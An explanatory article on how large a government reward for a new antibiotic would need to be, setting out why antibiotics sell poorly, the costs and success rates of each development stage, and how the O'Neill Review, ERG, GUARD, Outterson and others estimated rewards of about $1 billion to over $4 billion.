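# How large a reward would bring forth a new antibiotic, and how a subsidy for AI safety could be sized

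## Why new antibiotics lose money and what a reward is meant to do

Antibiotics are drugs that kill bacteria or stop them from growing. Bacteria evolve defences against them, known as antimicrobial resistance, so each drug cures fewer infections over time. In 2023, about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide was resistant to antibiotics, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) report *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026).

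Medicine needs new antibiotics to replace the ones that fail, and it relies on private companies to develop them. Several companies that recently developed one went bankrupt even after the drug was approved. Since about 2010, economists and government advisers have proposed that governments pay developers a reward for each important new antibiotic, and most of the proposed rewards are between one and several billion dollars. A government that wanted to subsidise safety research at the companies training the most capable AI models would face a similar problem in deciding how much to pay, since there too private firms pay for work that largely benefits other people.

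### Why a useful drug sells badly

New antibiotics sell poorly mainly because of stewardship, the practice of keeping a good new drug for patients whom the older ones have failed. Doctors do this because every course of an antibiotic gives bacteria a chance to evolve resistance to it. Evans, Meyer and Conti (2024), in *Sizing A Market Entry Reward for the Development of New Antibiotics*, call stewardship perhaps the most important of four causes of low sales, and they note that the better the new drug, the stronger the case for holding it back. WHO sorts antibiotics into three groups, Access, Watch and Reserve. Outterson, Orubu and colleagues (2021), in *Patient access in fourteen high-income countries to new antibacterials*, found that all but one of the recently approved drugs on WHO's list were in the Reserve group.

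Courses of antibiotics are also short, usually three days to three weeks, whereas a diabetic may take the same medicine for life. The price per day would have to be very high to make up for this. *Market concentration of new antibiotic sales* (Rahman, Lindahl and colleagues, 2021) found that ten of the more expensive new antibiotics brought in an average of $275 for a day's dose. At that price a ten-day course brings in $2,750, and the drug would need 100,000 patients a year to earn $275 million.

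Most infections still respond to old drugs whose patents have expired, so new antibiotics must compete with cheap generic copies. *To Push or To Pull?* cites a 2015 study that put the British price of vancomycin, which is widely used in hospitals, at under £35 a day. Companies have trouble justifying a higher price for a new antibiotic because they usually win approval with a non-inferiority trial, which shows only that the drug works no worse than an older one. Outterson and colleagues explain that in many European countries, such a trial automatically ties reimbursement for the new drug to the price of the old one. New drugs also compete with each other. According to *Current economic and regulatory challenges in developing antibiotics for Gram-negative bacteria*, meropenem-vaborbactam, a treatment for some highly resistant infections, earned just $11 million in its first year because a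 rival, ceftazidime-avibactam, was already on sale.

The last cause is the way insurers pay hospitals, where doctors use most of the new antibiotics. In the United States an insurer typically pays the hospital one fixed sum for a patient's stay, which covers the doctors, tests and drugs. A hospital that chooses a $275-a-day antibiotic over a generic pays the difference itself.

### What the drugs have earned

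Outterson and colleagues identified 18 antibacterial drugs that regulators in the United States, Europe, Canada or Japan approved between 2010 and 2019, and collected their sales for the twelve months to June 2020. The median drug sold $16.2 million. Three drugs passed $100 million, none passed $150 million, and the 18 together took in $714 million. For comparison, the anti-inflammatory drug Humira earned $62 billion in its first decade.

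Evans and colleagues, citing this study, give a worldwide average of $46 million a year alongside the $16 million median. That average is plausible as a global figure, though it does not follow directly from the study's total. The sales data cover only each drug's first market, which was the United States for 17 of the 18, and the $714 million total divided by 18 is about $40 million. Rahman and colleagues found that the United States accounted for 84% of sales of their ten drugs, so adding the rest of the world would raise the average to roughly $47 million. The median is a better guide to what a developer can expect, because the three best sellers pull the average up.

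A few drugs have done much better since. Goh, McEnany and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the fair share gap for antibacterial innovation*, report that in 2024 ceftazidime-avibactam had sales of $336 million in the European Union and the G7 group of large rich economies, and cefiderocol $219 million. These are the two best sellers among recent antibiotics, and ceftazidime-avibactam had been on the market for nine years by then. The sales figures also don't subtract manufacturers' confidential rebates.

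Sales of a typical antibiotic do not cover even the cost of keeping it available. On the estimates below, a company given an approved antibiotic for free could still struggle to break even. Rahman and colleagues estimated that the average drug's first eight years of revenue were worth $240 million at launch, counting later income as worth less than earlier income. They compared this with $92 million to $222 million for follow-up studies, monitoring and related work in the first five years, plus about $250 million for manufacturing. Outterson (2021), in a newsletter written with the physician John Rex, put the cost of maintaining an approved antibiotic at $300 million to $400 million over ten years.

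Poor quality is probably part of the reason new antibiotics sell badly, but the better drugs did not sell well enough, soon enough, to make the class as a whole profitable. Outterson and colleagues responded to the quality explanation by noting that the five drugs rated innovative by WHO or the Pew Charitable Trusts, an American non-profit, had also sold poorly. That response is only partly convincing today, since both of the big earners of 2024 were among those five.

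Four sponsors of the 18 drugs filed for bankruptcy after their drug's first approval, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Antibiotic development needs economic incentives* (2021) reports that the companies behind 5 of 15 antibiotics approved since 2010 collapsed. Others limited where they sold. Only two of the 18 drugs had reached Canadian patients by the end of 2020. The Indian company Cipla, which owned plazomicin after its original developer went bankrupt, withdrew its European application because the extra studies would have made the drug unviable there. The number of large pharmaceutical companies developing antibiotics fell from 18 in 1990 to six by 2020. An Access to Medicine Foundation analysis, covered by allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), found that the large companies' antibiotic output had slowed considerably over the past five years.

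WHO's *Analysis of antibacterial agents in clinical and preclinical development* (2025) counted 90 antibacterial products in human trials or under regulatory review on 15 February 2025, down from 97 in the previous review. Fifty are conventional antibiotics, and the rest are products such as antibodies and viruses that attack bacteria. Between the two counts, regulators approved four products and developers abandoned ten. WHO regards 15 of the 90 as innovative, and only five of those work against the bacteria it ranks as most dangerous. More programmes, 232, are in earlier-stage research, but 90% of the companies involved have fewer than 50 employees, according to WHO's news summary of the review.

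### From laboratory to pharmacy

Drug candidates pass through a fixed series of stages, and most fail along the way. The figures below come from a 2020 WHO financial model, as tabulated by Evans and colleagues. The last column, calculated from the success rates, shows how many candidates must enter each stage, on average, for one to be approved.

| Stage | What happens | Years | Cost per candidate | Chance of passing | Candidates needed |
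|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Discovery work, then tests in the laboratory and in animals | 3.8 | $14.7m | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| Phase 1 | First human trials, mainly for safety | 1.5 | $10.1m | 61.0% | 5.9 |
| Phase 2 | First trials in patients, to find the dose and signs of benefit | 1.9 | $26.3m | 45.6% | 3.6 |
| Phase 3 | Larger trials, usually against an existing drug | 2.0 | $96.3m | 69.1% | 1.7 |
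| Approval | A regulator reviews the evidence | 1.1 | $15.5m | 87.5% | 1.1 |

The whole path takes a little over ten years. Phase 3 is by far the most expensive stage for a single candidate, but because so many candidates fail, the preclinical stage costs more per approved drug. Sixteen preclinical candidates at $14.7 million each cost about $238 million, while 1.7 phase 3 trials cost about $159 million. Anyone who pays for one new antibiotic therefore also has to pay for the fifteen candidates that failed. A candidate that has passed phase 1, which investors call a phase 2-ready asset, has already survived much of that risk and needs a smaller inducement.

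Success rates are uncertain. The model implies that 17% of candidates entering phase 1 reach the market. *Pandemic preparedness* cites a US Food and Drug Administration analysis in which 23% of antibacterial programmes begun between 2000 and 2009 won approval, down from 40% of those begun in the 1980s and 1990s.

People in the field disagree about whether antibiotics are unusually hard to develop. Brassel, Firth and colleagues (2023), in *Designing a Value-Based Delinked Pull Incentive*, a report funded by the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association, say that antibiotics fail more often than other drugs because many promising compounds are toxic. Evans and colleagues consider the technical risk ordinary, noting that antibiotics have historically done worse than other drugs before human trials but better during them. They blame the low payoff from a finished drug instead. If they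 are right, grants that make research cheaper will not be enough.

### Paying before success and paying after it

A *push incentive* is money that a developer receives before approval, whether or not the drug succeeds, such as a grant from CARB-X, a partnership that funds early antibiotic projects. A *pull incentive* is money that a funder promises in advance and pays only after success, such as a prize for the first approved drug against a named bacterium. When a project fails, the public bears the loss under a push incentive and investors bear it under a pull incentive. Some schemes mix the two. Evans and colleagues suggest paying part of a reward when a drug completes phase 2, so that the government shares the risk of phase 3.

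Push money cannot save a company that goes bankrupt after its drug is approved, so most of the argument about large sums concerns pull incentives. A *market entry reward* is a pull incentive paid as a lump sum or in a few instalments once a regulator approves the drug, usually on top of sales revenue. For example, a fund might pay the developer in five yearly instalments while the developer sells the drug as usual. A *subscription* is a fixed yearly payment for access to a drug, however much of it doctors use. England has paid for two antibiotics this way, and people in the field call it the "Netflix model".

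These payments differ in how far they separate, or *delink*, the developer's income from the number of doses sold. Under *partial delinkage*, the developer keeps its sales income as well as the reward, as in the example of the five instalments. Under *full delinkage*, the payment replaces sales income, as when a health service pays a flat annual fee however many doses it uses. Full delinkage fits stewardship better, because a company that earns nothing from an extra dose has no reason to press doctors to prescribe it. But it costs the government more, because the fee has to make up for the developer's lost sales income.

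A pull incentive works only if investors believe it will be paid. A company starting preclinical work today would collect its reward more than ten years from now, by which time a different government may be in power. Evans and colleagues cite the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas that the US Congress funded and then cancelled after digging had begun.

### What an investor needs to see

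Suppose a company spends $100 million today and receives $200 million in ten years. Its money grows by about 7.2% a year, because 1.072 to the tenth power is roughly 2. This 7.2% is the project's *internal rate of return* (IRR), the yearly rate at which its expected income just covers its expected costs. If the $200 million arrived after four years instead, the IRR would be about 19%.

Whether 7.2% is enough depends on what the investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. The yearly return they require is the *cost of capital*. Evans and colleagues cite an estimate of 10.5% for the pharmaceutical industry and set their target at 11%. At 11%, $100 million grows to $284 million in ten years, so a project that pays $200 million falls short. *Discounting* reverses this calculation. Dividing $200 million by 1.11 ten times gives $70 million, the income's value today. Subtracting the $100 million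 outlay leaves a net present value of minus $30 million.

So far success was certain. If only one such project in two succeeds, the income from a success must be twice as large, or $568 million, for the company to break even at 11%. Weighting each cost and each income by the chance that it ever arises gives the *expected net present value* (eNPV). In this simple case

eNPV = p × R / (1 + r)^t − C

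where p is the chance of success, R the income, r the cost of capital, t the number of years until the money arrives and C the outlay today. A model of a real antibiotic does the same for every stage in the table.

The income needed to justify an investment depends heavily on the discount rate, r. Evans and colleagues cite surveys in which venture capitalists seek returns of around 20%, and industry estimates that drug companies earn 4% to 6%. To justify spending $100 million now, a company would need a guaranteed income of $619 million in ten years if r is 20%, but only $163 million if r is 5%. Discounting also makes a reward paid in installments worth less than its headline total. At 11%, $1 billion paid in ten equal yearly installments, starting a year after approval, is worth about $589 million on approval day.

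A government can set a reward too low or too high. If the reward leaves a project's eNPV below zero, a company that was going to pass on the project still will. The government keeps its money but loses years relying on a policy that doesn't work, and if a drug that was coming anyway qualifies, it pays and gains nothing. Once the reward is large enough to change the company's decision, every further dollar is profit for the developer and a waste of public money. The threshold also differs between projects, so a reward just large enough to get a company to begin preclinical work will overpay the owner of a drug already in phase 3. Darrow and Powers (2025) cite a 2022 report in which the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, said the market entry rewards under discussion might be too high, but most of the cost models suggest they are too low.

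## Cost models and the first estimates of about $1 billion

To size a reward with a cost model, the modeller estimates what an antibiotic costs to develop, how long that takes and how often candidates fail, then solves the eNPV calculation for the payment that would make the project worth starting. Economists and consultants produced five well-known estimates of this kind between 2011 and 2017. Four were between $0.8 billion and $1.4 billion per drug, and the fifth was $2.6 billion.

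### Solving for the reward

A company developing a drug pays for each stage separately and can stop after any of them. For one candidate about to enter preclinical work,

eNPV = P × (M + S − A) / (1 + r)^T − D

The terms are as follows.

- P is the chance that the candidate wins approval, which is the success rates of all five stages multiplied together.
- M is the reward, paid as a lump sum on the day of approval.
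- S is the value on that day of the drug's future sales income, after manufacturing costs.
- A is the value on that day of what the company must still spend after approval, for example on follow-up studies.
- r is the cost of capital and T the number of years from today to approval.
- D is the expected cost of development, discounted to today.

D is the sum of each stage's cost multiplied by the chance that a candidate reaches that stage. If preclinical work costs $10 million and 17.3% of candidates pass it, a $10 million phase 1 trial adds $1.73 million to D, or slightly less after discounting.

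To find the reward, the modeller picks a target for eNPV, called K here, and rearranges the formula:

M = (K + D) × (1 + r)^T / P + A − S

Multiplying by (1 + r)^T adds the return that investors require for waiting until approval. Dividing by P covers the cost of the candidates that failed. The reward then rises by what the company must spend after approval and falls by what it can earn from sales. With K at zero, investors earn exactly the cost of capital.

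### The O'Neill Review

The best-known estimate came from Britain. In July 2014 the prime minister, David Cameron, asked the economist Jim O'Neill to analyse drug resistance worldwide and propose international action against it. The resulting Review on Antimicrobial Resistance, usually called the O'Neill Review, ran for two years. The UK government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, supported it, but it was independent of both.

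O'Neill's team first proposed paying a company a lump sum for each new antibiotic while letting it still sell the drug at a profit, an arrangement called partial delinkage. Evans and colleagues quote the team's early estimate of $1–1.3 billion for a payment meant to cover the average cost of developing a drug, including the projects that fail. More valuable drugs would earn more. The final report, *Tackling Drug-Resistant Infections Globally* (May 2016), widened the range to $0.8–1.3 billion.

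The Review planned for about 15 new antibiotics in a decade and estimated that rewarding them would cost about $16 billion, or $1.07 billion each. The rewards were the largest item in a programme of up to $40 billion over ten years. The rest would pay for things like an innovation fund for early research, new diagnostic tests, vaccines and public awareness campaigns.

O'Neill's team suggested several ways for governments to raise the money. The G20 countries could set aside a small share of their health budgets, or international institutions could redirect existing funds. Governments could also tax antibiotics, or reward developers with tradable vouchers instead of cash. The most contentious idea was a "pay or play" charge on the whole pharmaceutical industry, which a company could reduce by investing in research on resistance. This would shift much of the cost from taxpayers to drug companies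 that had left antibiotic research. The UK Government welcomed the final report and said it would take the recommendations forward.

### The Review's base case

Evans and colleagues list the inputs of the Review's base case, which uses a cost of capital of 11%. The last three columns of this table follow from those inputs if we assume that the company spends each stage's money halfway through the stage.

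| Stage | Years | Cost per candidate | Chance of passing | Candidates needed | Total spending | Value at approval, at 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 5.5 | $10m | 17.3% | 48.9 | $489m | $1,047m |
| Phase 1 | 0.9 | $10m | 33.0% | 8.5 | $85m | $130m |
| Phase 2 | 1.1 | $26m | 59.3% | 2.8 | $73m | $100m |
| Phase 3 | 1.8 | $96m | 75.8% | 1.7 | $159m | $189m |
| Approval | 0.75 | $4m | 79.7% | 1.3 | $5m | $5m |
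| After approval | 3 | $146m | – | 1 | $146m | $125m |
| All stages | | | | | $956m | $1,596m |

The number of candidates comes from working back from one approved drug. Since regulators approve 79.7% of applications, a company needs 1 / 0.797 = 1.25 applications, which takes 1.25 / 0.758 = 1.66 phase 3 trials, and so on back to 49 preclinical starts. Multiplying each number by the cost of its stage gives $956 million, or $0.96 billion. (The rounded entries add up to $1 million more.)

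The formula gives the same answer. One candidate has a 2.045% chance of approval and an expected development cost, D, of $10.54 million. Ten years at 11% multiplies that cost by 2.854, so the reward needed to cover development is 10.54 × 2.854 / 0.02045, or about $1,471 million. Adding the $125 million spent after approval brings the total to $1.6 billion, which is the reward a developer with no sales would need to break even.

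Most of this money goes on preclinical failures. Of the 49 candidates, 40 never reach a human trial, and together they cost $404 million. A successful drug's own costs, from the laboratory to the third year on the market, are only $292 million. Preclinical work accounts for half the spending. It accounts for two-thirds of the $1.6 billion because it comes first, so investors wait longest for a return on it. Phase 3 trials account for 12%.

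The result therefore depends heavily on the preclinical success rate, which is hard to measure because companies rarely publish their early failures. The 2020 WHO model assumes that 36.7% of candidates pass, about twice the Review's rate. Using that rate in the Review's base case cuts the break-even payment from $1.6 billion to $1.04 billion. The WHO model also assumes a higher phase 1 success rate, 61% against the Review's 33%, and using both WHO rates lowers the payment to about $0.76 billion. Raising the cost of the phase 3 trial by 10% would add only $19 million.

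In the base case, the Review's reward also could not cover costs on its own. After a payment of $1 billion to $1.3 billion, sales would have to cover the remaining $0.3 billion to $0.6 billion. With the final report's lower figure of $0.8 billion, they would have to cover another $0.8 billion. Recent antibiotics have averaged about $46 million a year in worldwide sales. Ten years of sales at that level are worth $271 million on approval day, discounted at 11%, before subtracting the cost of making the drug. A $1.3 billion reward would then fall about $30 million short of breaking even, and a $1 billion reward would fall more than $300 million short. Median sales are only $16 million a year, worth $95 million on approval day, so the shortfall would be larger for a typical drug.

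On the Review's inputs, the owner of a drug candidate that is ready for phase 2 trials needs a reward of only about $0.42 billion to break even. A flat reward of $1 billion would therefore pay some companies more than twice what they needed while failing to persuade others to start.

### The other early estimates

The earliest of the five estimates comes from *New Drugs to Tackle Antimicrobial Resistance* (2011), in which Priya Sharma and Adrian Towse asked what it would take to make antibiotic research attractive in Europe. They proposed an advance market commitment, a promise to subsidise purchases of a future product that meets a set specification. In their version, a government or charity commits to buying a fixed quantity at a fixed price. Evans and colleagues report that a commitment of $275 million a year for five years, $1.4 billion in all, would raise a project's value from minus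 $38 million to $150 million. Sharma and Towse had aimed for $200 million.

Their model was more optimistic than the Review's. They assumed that about 13 preclinical candidates would yield one drug, which implies spending roughly €0.5 billion per approval, and that the drug's sales would peak at $419 million a year. Even so, the project lost money without the commitment.

#### Payments for each stage passed

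In 2014 Aylin Sertkaya and colleagues at Eastern Research Group (ERG), a consulting firm, wrote *Analytical Framework for Examining the Value of Antibacterial Products* for the US Department of Health and Human Services. It estimated what new antibiotics are worth to society and what incentives would raise a company's eNPV at the start of preclinical work to $100 million. For a drug against serious skin infections, one option was a payment after each stage the drug passed: $59 million after preclinical work, $76 million after phase 1, $165 million after phase 2, $495 million after phase 3 and $124 million after approval, for a total of $919 million.

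That total is for a drug that passes every stage, and on ERG's success rates only 5.7% of candidates do. The government would also pay for candidates that pass some stages and fail later, so it would spend about $1.5 billion for each drug approved. Of that, $320 million would go to the five or so candidates that complete preclinical work.

The payments are also worth more to a developer than the same sum at approval, because the developer receives some of the money years earlier and with much greater certainty. At the start of preclinical work, ERG's five payments are worth about $35 million to the owner of one candidate, after allowing for the risk of failure and discounting at 11%. A single payment at approval would have to be $2.2 billion to be worth as much. So a government that discounts the future less heavily than investors can save money by paying in stages, though it also pays for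 drugs that fail.

ERG's $100 million also depended on the sales forecast, and the published summary of that forecast contains an error. Evans and colleagues quote it as $793 million a year for 20 years, "approximately $1.5 billion total", but 20 years at that rate would bring in almost $16 billion. Running the study's inputs through the formula, with all sales treated as profit, suggests that ERG used the annual figure. The staged payments then produce an eNPV of about $103 million, close to the target, compared with about $13 million if sales total $1.5 billion.

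ERG therefore probably used the larger figure, which is far too high. The 18 new antibiotics that Outterson and colleagues studied together took in $714 million in a year. The larger figure also implies that a preclinical candidate was worth about $68 million before any subsidy, which is hard to reconcile with the number of companies that had stopped developing antibiotics. With realistic sales, ERG's method would have produced much larger payments.

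#### The German reports

The German health ministry commissioned two reports for the Global Union for Antibiotics Research and Development (GUARD). The first, *Breaking through the Wall* (Chorzelski, Grosch and colleagues, 2015), brought together the Boston Consulting Group, the public-sector advisory firm ÖPP Deutschland and the Technical University of Berlin. It recommended ten measures, including research grants, a shared platform for clinical trials and a market entry reward "in the order of €1,000 million". Only drugs that met a published specification, based on the most urgent bacterial threats, would qualify. Like O'Neill, Chorzelski and colleagues wanted drug companies to help pay.

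They put the cost of clinical development at about €120 million, which they said was often prohibitive for small companies. This is close to the Review's figure of $132 million for taking one candidate through three phases of human trials. Their figure covers a single successful drug and leaves out failed candidates, preclinical work and the return that investors need.

The second GUARD report, *A Call for Concerted Action on Antibiotics Research and Development* (2017), turned the idea into a "Global Launch Reward" of $1 billion. A company would receive $600 million over the first three years after launch and $400 million over the next five, however much of the drug it sold. The report estimated that this would give a project an eNPV of about $300 million, three times ERG's target. It described $1 billion as low compared with other estimates, which ranged from $1 billion to $4 billion.

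GUARD reached a higher target with a modest payment by assuming a lower cost of capital (9%), lower development costs ($600 million) and peak sales of $300 million a year. The sales assumption matters most. With the Review's costs and GUARD's 9%, development and post-approval spending total $1.45 billion, valued at approval, and an eNPV of $300 million requires another $0.71 billion. GUARD's reward is worth about $0.75 billion on approval day, because the company waits up to eight years for it, so sales would have to supply the other $1.4 billion. With GUARD's own lower costs, sales would have to supply less, but still the larger part of the total.

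Few recent antibiotics have had sales of $300 million a year. In the 2024 figures that Goh and colleagues collected for the European Union and the G7, only ceftazidime-avibactam sold more than that. A company starting work in 2017 would have had little reason to count on such sales.

#### A yearly fee

*Time for a change in how new antibiotics are reimbursed* (Towse and colleagues, 2017) gives the highest of the five estimates. Towse and colleagues treated a new antibiotic as a kind of insurance. Health systems around the world would share a flat annual fee for having the drug available, and hospitals would pay $120 for each day of treatment, or $1,680 for a 14-day course. To reach an eNPV of $100 million, the fee would have to be $262 million a year for ten years, or $2.6 billion in all.

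Evans and colleagues list a success rate of 35% at every stage for this model. That must be a copying error, because it would mean 190 preclinical candidates and $7.6 billion in spending for each approved drug, which a fee of $2.6 billion could not repay. The real rates must have been higher at most stages, but without them nobody can check the $262 million from the summary.

#### The estimates on a common basis

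The five headline figures are for payments made at different times, so the table converts each into a single payment on approval day that would be worth the same to the developer. The conversion uses an 11% cost of capital for all five and assumes that yearly payments start one year after approval.

| Estimate | Headline total | When the developer is paid | Equivalent single payment at approval | eNPV target | Sales assumption |
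|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Towse (2011) | $1.4bn | Over 5 years after approval | $1.0bn | $200m | $419m in the peak year |
| ERG (2014) | $0.9bn | After each stage passed | $2.2bn | $100m | Probably $793m a year |
| O'Neill Review (2014–2016) | $0.8bn–$1.3bn | At approval | $0.8bn–$1.3bn | Cover average costs | Developer keeps its sales |
| GUARD (2017) | $1.0bn | Over 8 years after approval | $0.7bn | $300m | $300m in the peak year |
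| Towse and colleagues (2017) | $2.6bn | Over 10 years after approval | $1.5bn | $100m | $120 per day of treatment |

On this basis, ERG's estimate, which has one of the smallest headline totals at $0.9 billion, becomes the largest payment at $2.2 billion. The estimate from Towse and colleagues, whose headline total is nearly twice the next highest, falls to second. The estimates no longer agree on about $1 billion and instead range from $0.7 billion to $2.2 billion.

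The estimates also rely on much of the same evidence. GUARD's assumptions about the length and success rates of each stage resemble the Review's. DRIVE-AB, a European project whose simulations also pointed to a reward of about $1 billion, based its costs and success rates on ERG's. The 2020 WHO model uses almost the same costs as the Review for the three phases of human trials, which suggests a common source. If the shared figures are too low, so are most of the estimates. Kevin Outterson later argued that they were, because they left out part of companies' overheads.

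The Office of Health Economics (2017), a London research body, considered the Review's and GUARD's proposals and concluded that the problem needed a global solution, but that different regions might do best to reward developers in different ways rather than through one worldwide payment. These regional payments would still have to add up to the amount a developer needs.

### How much profit is enough

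Four of the five estimates aim for an eNPV between $100 million and $300 million, and the choice of target greatly affects the size of the reward. In standard financial theory, a company should accept any project with an eNPV above zero, because the cost of capital already includes the return that investors want. Zero would therefore be the natural target, and a higher one needs a justification.

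ERG admitted that its $100 million was "somewhat arbitrary", but defended it because similar studies had used similar figures and some of the experts it interviewed said that $100 million was the tipping point for smaller companies. The first reason is weak, since the other studies had to choose a number too. The second is better, but it is the opinion of a few people about one kind of company.

The 2017 GUARD report also relied on interviews. Small and medium-sized drug companies told its researchers that an eNPV of $200 million to $300 million would be "highly attractive". These companies stood to receive the reward, and the amount they found highly attractive may be well above the least they would accept. Neither study looked at which projects companies had started and how they had valued them. That would be better evidence, although companies keep such valuations private.

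The table uses the Review's base case to show the cost of a higher target. For a programme large enough to produce one drug on average, it gives the payments that a developer would need on approval day, from the reward and from sales after manufacturing costs, and the IRR that investors would earn.

| eNPV target for the programme | Payments needed at approval | IRR |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.60bn | 11% |
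| $100m | $1.88bn | 14.4% |
| $200m | $2.17bn | 17.2% |
| $300m | $2.45bn | 19.7% |

Each extra $100 million of eNPV costs $285 million, because the developer has to wait ten years for the money. GUARD's target corresponds to an IRR of almost 20%, about what venture capitalists say they look for, while ERG's gives about 14%. Disagreement over the target is therefore disagreement over the return that investors need. A modeller who combines a high cost of capital with a high target may count the same demand for profit twice.

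The table assumes that the target applies to a whole programme of 49 candidates. If it applied to each preclinical candidate separately, making a candidate worth $100 million at the outset would require payments of $15.6 billion on approval day, because a single candidate in the Review's base case has a 2% chance of approval. At a target of zero the distinction doesn't matter, because going from 49 candidates to one reduces the costs and the chance of success in the same proportion.

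ERG's $100 million target applied to a company starting preclinical work, and ERG's inputs reproduce that figure for a single candidate, which is why the target required such high sales. With Sharma and Towse's success rates, $275 million a year for five years adds only about $19 million to the value of one preclinical candidate, but they report a gain of $188 million. They were probably valuing a larger programme or a drug further along in development. Comparing their $200 million with ERG's $100 million is therefore misleading, because the two numbers may measure different things.

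A target above zero is reasonable because the estimates of cost and success are uncertain, and a company that trusts them completely will sometimes start projects that lose money. Small companies also can't spread their risk. Even with 49 candidates, a programme with the Review's success rates has a 36% chance of producing no drug, and most antibiotic developers have only a handful of candidates. Their investors can hold shares in many companies, but the managers, who make the decisions, depend on a single company.

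The main objection to $100 million is that it is too little to persuade a large company to develop an antibiotic. A large drug company has a limited number of scientists and trial teams, and it assigns them to the most valuable projects. If it can choose between an antibiotic worth $100 million and a cancer drug worth $500 million, it will develop the cancer drug, even though both are profitable. ERG mentions only smaller companies when it defends its figure, which leaves this objection unanswered. With the Review's inputs, payments would have to be worth about $3 billion at approval to make an antibiotic as valuable as the $500 million cancer drug.

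Large companies may matter less than the objection implies, because small companies backed by venture capital are developing at least 80% of prospective new antibiotics, according to Evans and colleagues. If a reward of about $1 billion were enough for the small companies, new antibiotics could be developed without the large ones.

But the small companies depend on the large ones. Venture investors usually get their money back when a bigger firm buys the company or the company goes public, and a buyer will pay only for the income it expects from the drug. The buyer also needs a good reason to spend its staff's time on an antibiotic. With a guaranteed reward, however, a small company could borrow against the promise to fund phase 3 and the launch without finding a buyer. The lower target is therefore easier to defend for a reward that governments have put into law than for one they have only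 announced.

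## Later cost models and why the figure rose

Since 2021, most estimates of the reward have been between $2.5 billion and $4.2 billion per drug, up from about $1 billion before. About half of the increase comes from spreading the payments over ten years, which makes them worth less to the developer, and about a third comes from higher estimates of costs and risks.

### Outterson's model

The higher figures began with a 2021 paper by Kevin Outterson, a law professor at Boston University who also runs CARB-X. *Estimating The Appropriate Size Of Global Pull Incentives For Antibacterial Medicines* used the same eNPV method as the earlier studies, but Outterson published the data and code so that other researchers could change the assumptions.

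His model covers 26 years of a drug's life, from the "hit-to-lead" stage, when chemists try to improve a compound that has shown some effect on bacteria, until generic copies reach the market. Outterson took the inputs from published studies where possible. The model then calculates the payment that would give the developer an expected IRR of 10%, as he explained in *Antibacterial R&D* (2021), a presentation to US government advisers.

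The blog Healthcare Economist quotes the main results:

| Where the developer starts | Source of income | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit-to-lead | Sales only | $1.9bn in the peak year | $1.6bn–$3.8bn |
| Hit-to-lead | Sales, plus a reward at approval | $2.2bn reward | $1.5bn–$4.8bn |
| Hit-to-lead | Ten-year subscription only | $4.2bn in total | $3.3bn–$8.9bn |
| Phase 2-ready | Sales, plus a reward at approval | $1.6bn reward | $0.9bn–$2.6bn |
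| Phase 2-ready | Ten-year subscription only | $3.1bn in total | $2.2bn–$4.8bn |

Without a reward, a new antibiotic would need sales of $1.9 billion in its best year. Of the antibiotics launched since 2000, only linezolid ($1.35 billion in 2015) and daptomycin ($1.31 billion in 2016) have passed $1 billion in annual sales.

The $1.9 billion looks high beside a subscription of $420 million a year. If sales rose steadily to $1.9 billion over ten years, they would be worth about $5.5 billion on approval day, discounted at 10%, more than twice the value of the subscription. The model must therefore deduct large costs for making and selling the extra doses, or assume that sales grow more slowly, as they did for linezolid, which took 15 years to reach its best year.

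The range for the ten-year subscription runs from about a fifth below the best estimate of $4.2 billion to more than double it, so under the model's assumptions that sum could be far too little but not far too much. Brassel and colleagues report that the results depend most on how much of the development cost grants cover, on peak-year sales, and on the success rates before and during human trials.

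Outterson found that even grants covering all preclinical work would leave antibiotics unprofitable, because clinical trials and post-approval work cost so much compared with sales. Even a non-profit developer would need a large reward. Without grants, though, the reward needed would be several billion dollars higher. He recommends subtracting from the reward any grants that a drug received for its clinical trials.

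### His four criticisms of earlier studies

In the newsletter announcing the paper, Outterson argued that five earlier studies, by ERG, the O'Neill Review, DRIVE-AB, the Boston Consulting Group and WHO, had set the reward too low. He acknowledged co-writing two of them.

He thought they had underestimated the cost of making and supporting a drug after approval. The clearest example is DRIVE-AB, which assumed post-approval costs of only $10 million, while Towse and colleagues assumed $354 million. If a company spends $354 million evenly over ten years, that spending is worth about $220 million on approval day at a 10% discount rate. The low assumption could have made DRIVE-AB's reward about $0.2 billion too small.

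He also criticised their sales forecasts, including ERG's, which assumed that a new antibiotic would earn as much as daptomycin, the most successful antibiotic of the previous two decades.

Another criticism, that the studies had overestimated preclinical success, is fair to some of them but not all. *Symposium on the Economics of AMR R&D Incentives* (2024), a report from Inserm, the French national institute for health research, draws on Outterson's model and counts 215 hit-to-lead projects for every six new drugs, or about 36 per approval. WHO's success rates imply only 16 preclinical candidates per approval, and ERG's about 18. But the O'Neill Review's base case implies 49, so the Review was more pessimistic than Outterson.

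Finally, he argued that the studies made partial delinkage look cheaper by counting only the reward and leaving out what hospitals and insurers pay for each dose.

Outterson's own results support him here. The $4.2 billion subscription pays out over ten years, so if the first payment comes a year after approval, it is worth $2.6 billion on approval day, discounted at 10%. The $0.4 billion gap between that and the $2.2 billion reward is roughly what the developer would earn from sales under the reward scheme, and health systems pay that too. The two schemes have to cost about the same, since the model gives the developer a 10% return under both. A finance ministry may still prefer the reward if somebody else pays the hospitals' bills.

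### What return investors want

Evans and colleagues took the viewpoint of venture capitalists, who usually judge an investment by its IRR. They drew the cost, length and success rate of each stage from published studies, generally using the median, and calculated the IRR that different rewards would produce. In their base case, the government pays the reward in ten yearly instalments after approval, and the drug also sells $50 million a year at its peak.

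| Target IRR | Yearly payment | Total over ten years | Value on approval day at the target IRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $150m | $1.5bn | $1.1bn |
| 11% | $260m | $2.6bn | $1.5bn |
| 18% | $500m | $5.0bn | $2.2bn |

Evans and colleagues prefer the 11% target. They note that a guaranteed reward could justify a lower target by making the investment less risky, and that a company developing the first drug of a new class might need a higher one. Even at 11%, their estimates of the reward range from $2.0 billion to $3.5 billion.

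They also argue that an IRR model is less sensitive to its assumptions than an eNPV model. This is doubtful, because the reward that produces an IRR of 11% also makes eNPV zero at a discount rate of 11%. IRR's advantage is that investors find it easier to interpret.

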